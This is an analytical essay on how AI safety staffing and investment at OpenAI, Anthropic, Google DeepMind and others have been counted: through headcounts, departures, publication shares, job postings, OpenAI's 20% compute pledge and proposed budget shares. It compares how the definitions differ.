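Howie Lempel, another participant in the discussion, answered with a wider list of safety-minded people who had left OpenAI. Hilton's count misses some important departures. It explicitly leaves out interpretability, so it does not include Chris Olah, although many people would call his work alignment research. None of the seven was at Anthropic, so the count also leaves out Dario Amodei, who co-founded the company. Hilton later added that the fact about the seven was not meant to give a complete picture of the split.

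He was right about the team, but Lempel's list is a better guide to how much concern for safety OpenAI had lost. The list can't be turned into a percentage, though, because "safety-minded" describes an attitude rather than a job, and nobody had listed the safety-minded people who stayed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described a later wave of departures to Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He said that about 30 people had been working on issues related to AGI safety and that about 16 were left in August 2024. That is a loss of about 14 people, or 47%. He said that people had left in a steady stream, each deciding individually and without coordinating.

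Goldman names ten of the people who left, including Sutskever, Leike, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and Jeffrey Wu, a lead author of the InstructGPT paper. Someone who regards InstructGPT as capabilities research might leave Wu out of the count or include him for his later work. With only 30 people in the group, reclassifying two changes the share who left by several percentage points.

Kokotajlo's figure of 30 and Hilton's figure of 30 are based on different definitions. Hilton counted people doing alignment research of any kind, while Kokotajlo counted people concerned with AGI, possibly including some who worked on governance. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI's alignment staff stayed the same size between 2022 and early 2024.

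Goldman points out that the 47% figure also leaves out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models. Some of those who remained had moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. Kokotajlo did not say whether his count of 16 included anyone who had joined during the year. If it did, more than 14 of the original group had left.

OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing safe systems, but it did not offer a different count. Kokotajlo had worked with many of these people, and the ten names make his estimate more credible. He was also an open critic of the company and had left four months earlier, so he may have known less about recent arrivals than about friends who resigned.

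People then repeated the number carelessly. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Goldman's article but says that "more than half" of the employees focused on AGI safety had left. Her article says "nearly half". The difference is small, since two more departures out of 30 would have made a majority, but the post uses "more than half" to support the claim that OpenAI had lost most of its most safety-conscious employees.

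The same post has figures for the whole company, which grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 about a year later. Combined with Kokotajlo's numbers, these suggest that AGI safety staff fell from about 3.9% of OpenAI to 0.9%, though both percentages are rough because the dates don't match exactly. Even if all 30 had stayed, other hiring would have reduced their share to 1.8%, a drop that would not be visible in a count of departures.

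Resignations have continued in 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, resigned from the company in protest. Mowshowitz says Robinson was not especially worried about existential risk and objected to more ordinary failures of care. A broad count of safety staff would include Robinson, but Kokotajlo's might not have, even though Robinson's departure was one of the year's most public. Mowshowitz also mentions three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, but he gives no total for the year.

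### Two counts of the whole field

Stephen McAleese has twice tried to count everyone who works on AI safety, including people at universities, charities and government institutes. His first attempt, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded work on biased AI or the safety of self-driving cars. It used "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety in this sense, including engineers and analysts. It classed machine learning and theory as technical research, and governance, policy and studies of the field, such as the post itself, as non-technical research.

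He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated the number of researchers at each, with a range he was 95% confident contained the true number. He considered staff pages the most reliable source, followed by asking people who worked at the organisation, then publications, then LinkedIn. For DeepMind, he gathered the publications the company had tagged as safety and counted the different authors. He sorted OpenAI's publications himself.

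His count for OpenAI therefore depended on the same judgement that Hilton and Habryka disagreed about. If he classed the InstructGPT paper as safety, its authors became candidates for the total, including some who would otherwise have been left out. Authorship also doesn't reliably show where someone works. Paul Christiano, for example, co-authored the InstructGPT paper but had worked on RLHF at OpenAI only until 2020.

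The unit is not entirely clear either. McAleese wrote that he was counting full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people each working 20 hours a week made one researcher. But he also wrote that he would count only people who worked full time on AI safety. If many people at a company spend one day a week on safety, the first rule counts a fifth of each person and the second counts none of them.

He estimated that there were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, and rounded these to 300 and 100, or about 400 in total. His ranges were 99 to 558 for technical researchers and 41 to 203 for non-technical ones. He got them by adding together the lower bounds for all the organisations, and then the upper bounds. This would make the ranges too wide if the errors were unrelated, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel out. But a different definition of safety work would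 shift many of the estimates in the same direction, and a wide range is reasonable for that kind of uncertainty.

Other estimates from 2022 were mostly lower. McAleese cites Benjamin Todd's figure of about 100 technical researchers and two other estimates between 100 and 200. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on reducing existential risk from AI, but gave a range of 100 to 1,500. Todd also put the number of capabilities researchers at more than 100,000. McAleese thought the real number was far smaller, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. A comparison of the two fields' sizes therefore depends on how strictly one defines each.

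Readers corrected several entries. One argued that the non-technical total should be about 55, because some of the research centres on the list employed only a few people who worked on AI safety. McAleese removed two organisations and lowered his estimates for some others. When another reader said that OpenAI had more than five non-technical safety staff, McAleese raised his estimate from 5 to 10. These corrections improved the list, but they also show that some of the numbers were based on little information.

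Three years later, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese estimated about 600 FTE in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in total. He found organisations using Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and made what he called an intuitive guess for each one based on its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. After a reader noticed that one organisation appeared twice, he corrected the list, which now has 629 technical FTE, 604 of them at organisations that were still active.

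These are his estimates for the large laboratories. A dash means that a laboratory does not appear in that list.

| Laboratory | Technical, 2022 (95% range) | Technical, 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 (95% range) | Non-technical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | 10 (1–20) | 10 |
| DeepMind, later Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | 10 (1–20) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | – | – |
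| Meta | – | 5 | – | – |

His 2022 range for technical researchers at OpenAI includes both Habryka's 10 and Hilton's 30, so it can't help decide between them. The drop from 20 to 15 at OpenAI fits the departures Kokotajlo described, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty in the 2022 estimate. The four companies account for 90 of the 604 technical FTE in 2025. The largest entry is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50.

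### Objections to the 2025 count

A reader on LessWrong was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese said he had counted teams that worked full time on technical AI safety or interpretability, and had estimated their size partly from what they published. He acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, a third more than his figure.

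McAleese also published *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a university researcher objected that it really counted people at AI safety organisations. The count misses the many academics who work on safety without calling it that or belonging to such an organisation, and it includes employees of safety organisations who do other work. The researcher expected the omissions to be the larger error, and McAleese agreed that he was using the organisations as a proxy for the field.

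For some of the broader research centres, the count is too high. McAleese gave 25 FTE to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which covers many topics in AI governance, ethics and the humanities. Someone who worked there said that perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to the risks from very powerful AI, which would be about six people. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated. The same person saw no reason to include some large companies and leave out others, and McAleese promised to add more of them to the non-technical list.

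These differences make it hard to say how much the field grew between 2022 and 2025. McAleese's entry for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 to 25, and by the employee's estimate most of that increase came from counting more kinds of work. The 2025 non-technical list also includes campaign groups such as Pause AI, while the 2022 list was meant to cover research. On the other hand, the largest item in the 2022 technical total was a group of 80 independent researchers, students and others who did not belong to any listed organisation, and the 2025 list has no such group. Without that group, the technical total would have tripled, from 197 to 604, instead of doubling.

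In 2025 McAleese calculated that technical staff had been growing by 21% a year, down from 28% in his 2022 model. The difference may come from a change in his assumptions. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since it began. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its present size, so that Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. That makes the early totals too high and the estimated growth too slow. His totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 30% a year, though that figure includes the changes in whom he counted.

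This affects one reader's conclusion that safety research was growing more slowly than capabilities research. The reader estimated growth in capabilities at 30 to 40% a year. If safety research was really growing at about 30%, there may have been little difference.

Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years, and suggested that he kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the true number in 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate. McAleese answered that the new assumption about past sizes explained part of the revision, but that he had also found more organisations, which supports the reader's explanation.

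### A count of four companies in 2026

The journalist Parmy Olson asked the large laboratories how many people worked on safety, and they declined to tell her. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the numbers from public sources. Olson (2026) published the results on 18 March in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, which the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*.

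Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other pages. It identified 373 people who worked full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so the people identified made up at most 3.4% of staff. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

The definition was much broader than McAleese's. It covered aligning AI with human values, keeping systems secure, and preventing chatbots from worsening users' mental illness. Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts, people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws. Many people who report bugs are not employees, and if Glass.ai left them out of the 11,000, the share's numerator includes people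 who are missing from its denominator.

McAleese's figure for Anthropic in 2025 was 40 FTE, and Glass.ai's figure six months later was 119 people. Much of the difference is probably due to how broadly each defined safety staff. Anthropic was also growing, but these two figures don't show how much of the increase was new staff.

Mint reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate of 119 was well below the number of people whose day job was to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing. Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. xAI did not reply.

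The companies may well be right, since a search of public profiles will miss people who don't describe their work online, as Olson herself says. But if safety work is spread across Anthropic's teams, as the company says, that is a reason to count in FTE. Anthropic is much better placed to do this than Glass.ai, because a manager can estimate how much of a team's time goes to safety tests. If a company disputes an outside figure but keeps its own private, readers can't check its objection.

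Olson takes the small number as a sign that safety is not the priority the companies claim. The comparison with the total is weak evidence for this, because most of the other 10,600 people don't build more powerful models. They include salespeople, lawyers and accountants. In Hilton's figures for 2022, counting only researchers instead of all staff raises the alignment share from 10% to 21%.

A small team can also have a large effect, which a headcount would miss. According to Olson, one person was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic uses to guide the behaviour of its model Claude, and a core group of about a dozen did most of the protein research that won a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's chief executive. She cites both as work that received attention out of proportion to the size of its staff.

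Glass.ai's 3.4% and the 10% from Hilton's figures cover different companies and different kinds of work, so they do not show that the share of safety staff has fallen by two thirds. A change in definition alone would not explain the lower share, because Glass.ai used the wider definition. Rapid hiring of other staff, which contributed to a fall in the share at OpenAI in 2024, probably explains some of the difference, and so do the safety workers whom Glass.ai could not find.

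Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers in August 2026, which would make a new count using Glass.ai's definition hard to interpret. If all of them qualified, Anthropic's total would rise from 119 to about 269 with no additional alignment researchers.

### What a count has to state

Anyone who publishes a count should say who is in it. The main choices are whether to include applied staff, policy researchers, security staff and people on temporary contracts. The count needs a rule for projects such as InstructGPT and WebGPT, even if that is only a list of the ones included. The count should also give its unit, its date and the total that any percentage refers to.

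The date of a headcount matters more in AI than in most industries. OpenAI's staff more than doubled in the year to October 2024. At that rate, dividing the current number of safety staff by the total headcount from six months earlier would overstate their share by about half.

| Count | Who is included | InstructGPT and WebGPT | Unit | Total for comparison | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton | Alignment researchers at OpenAI | Included | People | 145 researchers; about 290 staff | August 2022 |
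| Habryka | People working on safety at OpenAI, in his judgement | Excluded | FTE | Hilton's figures | August 2022 |
| McAleese, first count | People working to reduce existential risk from AI | Not stated | FTE, but also "full-time" people | None | 2022 |
| Kokotajlo | Staff working on AGI safety at OpenAI | Not stated | People | About 30 before the departures | August 2024 |
| McAleese, second count | Staff of AI safety organisations and of safety teams elsewhere | Not stated | FTE | None | September 2025 |
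| Glass.ai | Anyone it could identify as doing safety-related work at four companies | Not stated | People working full time | More than 11,000 staff | March 2026 |

Anyone counting safety staff in 2025 or 2026 would need to say how they treat the successors of old projects such as these two. Those successors are mainly the training of commercial models on human feedback and work on getting them to cite reliable sources.

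One sentence can give the date of a count, the total number of staff, and who was included or left out. Hilton's figure, for example, could be written as: "In August 2022, about 30 of OpenAI's roughly 145 researchers worked on alignment, counting those on InstructGPT and WebGPT but not applied staff."

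## Counting papers, job openings and compute

The large laboratories won't disclose how many people work on safety. Outsiders have instead judged how much a company puts into safety from its papers, its job advertisements and, in OpenAI's case, an earlier promise to give a fixed share of its computing power to alignment research. These measures avoid guesses about who works on safety part time, but each still requires deciding whether projects such as InstructGPT and WebGPT count as safety work.

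### Publications from three laboratories

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index of publications. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021, and the DeepMind index to 2023. He used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted a publication as safety research if its probability of being about safety rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's share over time.

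The curves rise for OpenAI, rise slightly for DeepMind and fall clearly for Anthropic. Finke was surprised, because people he knew ranked Anthropic well ahead of the others. He concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally. He also notes that the 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do, so the ranking is uncertain.

In a cross-post of the article, Finke says his result accurately measures something only dubiously connected to what he wanted to know. He worries mainly that every publication counts as one unit, although adding a paper to an index is a much smaller step than putting a post on a company's front page. He suggests weighting publications by their number of authors. He also thinks Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while the teams behind products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, began to post more.

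Readers found further problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched, so some of its apparent decline may reflect where it posts. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to Gemini, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that the laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 10 of the capabilities projects. Safety then makes up 60% of its papers but only 20% of its projects. If the company stops publishing its capabilities projects, safety's share of its papers rises to 100% even though its mix of projects stays the same.

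A classifier that goes by title could easily label the InstructGPT blog post as safety and the paper as capabilities. OpenAI announced the project on its blog as "Aligning language models to follow instructions", but the paper's title begins with "Training" and doesn't mention alignment.

### Which papers qualify

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, covers safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it was relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse, and if it either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. The researchers reviewed each paper manually, reading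 the title and abstract, and the rest of the paper when they were unsure.

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers. The largest category, with 31 papers (39%), was "enhancing human feedback", which includes RLHF. A critic who counts that whole category as capabilities research would be left with 49. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

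InstructGPT should qualify, since it dates from early 2022, its first author worked at OpenAI, and RLHF is a key technique in the category. But the summary describes the category as covering cases where people might struggle to give adequate feedback, and InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged everyday answers without help. WebGPT fits that description much better, but it came out in December 2021, a month too early.

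Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS: Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In a comment on the post, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind complained that the human-feedback category included almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. He also estimated that an automatically generated list used in the study missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. He declined to add them because doing so for only one company would make the comparison inconsistent.

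Conmy pointed out that the study counted some of Anthropic's regular research updates but not DeepMind blog posts of similar quality. Delaney explained that Anthropic's website listed the updates as papers, and that he had deferred to each company on what to call a paper. Deferring to companies keeps the researchers' own judgement out of the count, but it lets a company raise its total by relabelling its posts as papers. Fixing an error in the search code raised IAPS's count from the 61 papers first reported to 80.

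The study gives no share for safety because it did not count the companies' other papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, estimates safety's share of AI research worldwide. ETO defines AI safety research as work that aims to make sure AI systems do their intended job in real use and cause few harmful side effects. Staff labelled a sample of articles using this definition, and ETO used the labels to develop a classifier, which it ran on a large collection of articles in English.

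ETO's definition includes robustness, explainability, bias, and alignment with human values and intentions. It normally excludes work that makes AI generally more accurate or efficient, and it is less likely to include articles that rely on benchmark gains to show their value. InstructGPT would probably count, because its abstract is about following users' intentions and its main evidence is people's preferences. WebGPT is harder to classify, because its designers' aims included truthful answers, but looking things up can also make a model more accurate.

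| Count | Rule | InstructGPT | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | A language model judges from the title that the work is probably about safety | Probably included under the blog title; less certain under the paper's title | Uncertain |
| Delaney and colleagues | Relevant to avoiding large-scale accidents or misuse; tied to one of three companies; January 2022 to July 2024 | Probably included | Excluded by its date |
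| ETO | Focused on making AI work as intended with few harmful side effects | Probably included | Uncertain |

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimated that about 30,000 safety articles came out between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, which is still about 2% because AI research as a whole also grew. ETO defines safety broadly enough that its ten companies with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 include the engineering firm Bosch, with 93, and the Chinese search company Baidu, with 76, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

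A narrower count from 2026 covers papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. Safety papers made up 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. The count puts truthfulness in a separate category from safety, so a paper like WebGPT might not qualify, while one like InstructGPT could count as alignment training. A lab's total also depends on how papers are credited. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers, but 107 had at least one author from the lab.

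Anyone can repeat a publication count, and papers are better evidence of what people did than job titles are. But companies decide what to publish, and Delaney and colleagues note that a company may withhold safety research if the same results would help competitors build more capable models. Publication counts may therefore miss a lot of the work that is hardest to classify.

### Job openings

Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed job openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026. They sorted the openings mainly by business function and by the product or input they served, such as sales, research, robotics or custom chips. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson report no figure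 for safety jobs.

Their figures suggest that such a number could be small. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, so it had roughly 700 openings. About 50 of these were in research, so five jobs in alignment research would have been 10% of the research openings but less than 1% of the total. Openings for engineers who monitor misuse would probably not be counted as research.

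An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, counted 58 openings at OpenAI in its "Trust & Safety" category in May 2026, about 9% of the company's total. It dismisses them as a requirement for government contracts, though a job advertisement is poor evidence of a company's motives. Hilton had listed the Trust and Safety team among those he thought useful for reducing existential risk. Another tracker of safety hiring, *Coverage roster*, sorts jobs by employer and includes Anthropic only for comparison. That avoids classifying Anthropic's jobs one by one, but leaves the company's alignment researchers out of the main count.

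Job advertisements are public and up to date, and they don't depend on employees describing their work on LinkedIn. But Denain and Hutcheson warn that advertisements describe the jobs a company wants to fill, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. A team that keeps losing people may advertise more than a stable one. If OpenAI had advertised replacements for the AGI safety staff who left in 2024, its safety openings would have risen while the team was shrinking. Advertisements also don't show internal moves, such as Anthropic's transfer of product engineers in August 2026.

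### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Headcounts, papers and job openings don't show whether researchers have the computing power, or compute, they need for their experiments. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company called its new Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

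Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. About six people familiar with its work told him this anonymously, and said the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

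A later *New Yorker* article, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026), cites four people who worked on or closely with the team and said it actually got 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. A percentage of total compute would not show this unless it was adjusted for chip quality. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. The article also says that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic.

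One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year followed by a large final allocation. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year. The table shows what share of each year's compute would have satisfied the pledge if compute grew at the same rate and the amount secured by July 2023 was the first year's supply.

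| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, so only the first column applies. The reported 1 to 2% is well below what the first two readings require. It satisfies only the last, under which nearly all the compute would have arrived after the team was dissolved.

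OpenAI could argue that other teams' work counted towards the pledge. The announcement said these teams would contribute everything from new methods to "scaling them up to deployment", which could cover a lot of work on commercial models. But it described the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work, and said that RLHF would not be enough for superintelligence, so most post-training of products should not count. Murati's reported remark also makes it unlikely that the company was meeting the pledge elsewhere. It is fairly clear that OpenAI did not give the team what it had led people to expect, but nobody can calculate how much compute the company as a whole used on the problem without deciding which other projects to include.

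InstructGPT's additional training used less than 2% of the compute that went into GPT-3's original training. The amount of compute counted as alignment research therefore depends mostly on whether it includes training GPT-3, which the alignment team needed as a starting point.

Measuring compute accounts for cases where a company hires safety researchers but gives them too little to work with. It also gives more weight to research that uses a lot of chips. A theorist or a policy researcher may use almost none, and a team that finds a way to run its experiments with less compute would seem to be doing less safety work.

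### A third of the research budget

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Spending is a more complete measure than compute because it includes salaries as well as chips, so it also counts policy research and theory. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, a share of the current budget also doesn't shrink as a company grows.

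A target for safety's share of spending is just as hard to check without a rule for classifying work that improves both safety and usefulness. Suppose a company with a $900 million research budget spends $90 million on work that everybody considers safety research, $240 million on training its models with human feedback and getting them to cite reliable sources, and $570 million on making them more capable. Safety's share is 10% if the middle item doesn't count and 37% if it does. The company could meet a target between those figures by relabeling that item, without reassigning any staff or chips.

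Counting half of the middle item would give 23%, but that fraction would be arbitrary. Publishing the three amounts separately would be more informative. Habryka could then count only the $90 million, and Christiano could add as much of the $240 million as he thought justified. Anthropic already divides its research into three similar categories and could report what it spends on each.

The company would also have to explain how it divides shared costs. A training run may supply the model for both a product and a safety experiment, and charging half of the run to safety would raise the reported safety share without paying for any additional research. Auditors could check whether a company followed its own rule from year to year, but two companies' figures would be comparable only if both used the same rule.

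Outsiders can estimate some of the totals. Epoch AI tracks the revenue, staff and compute of leading AI companies, and puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Only the companies can say how much of such a total went to safety research, and how much went to projects they would also have paid for to improve their products.
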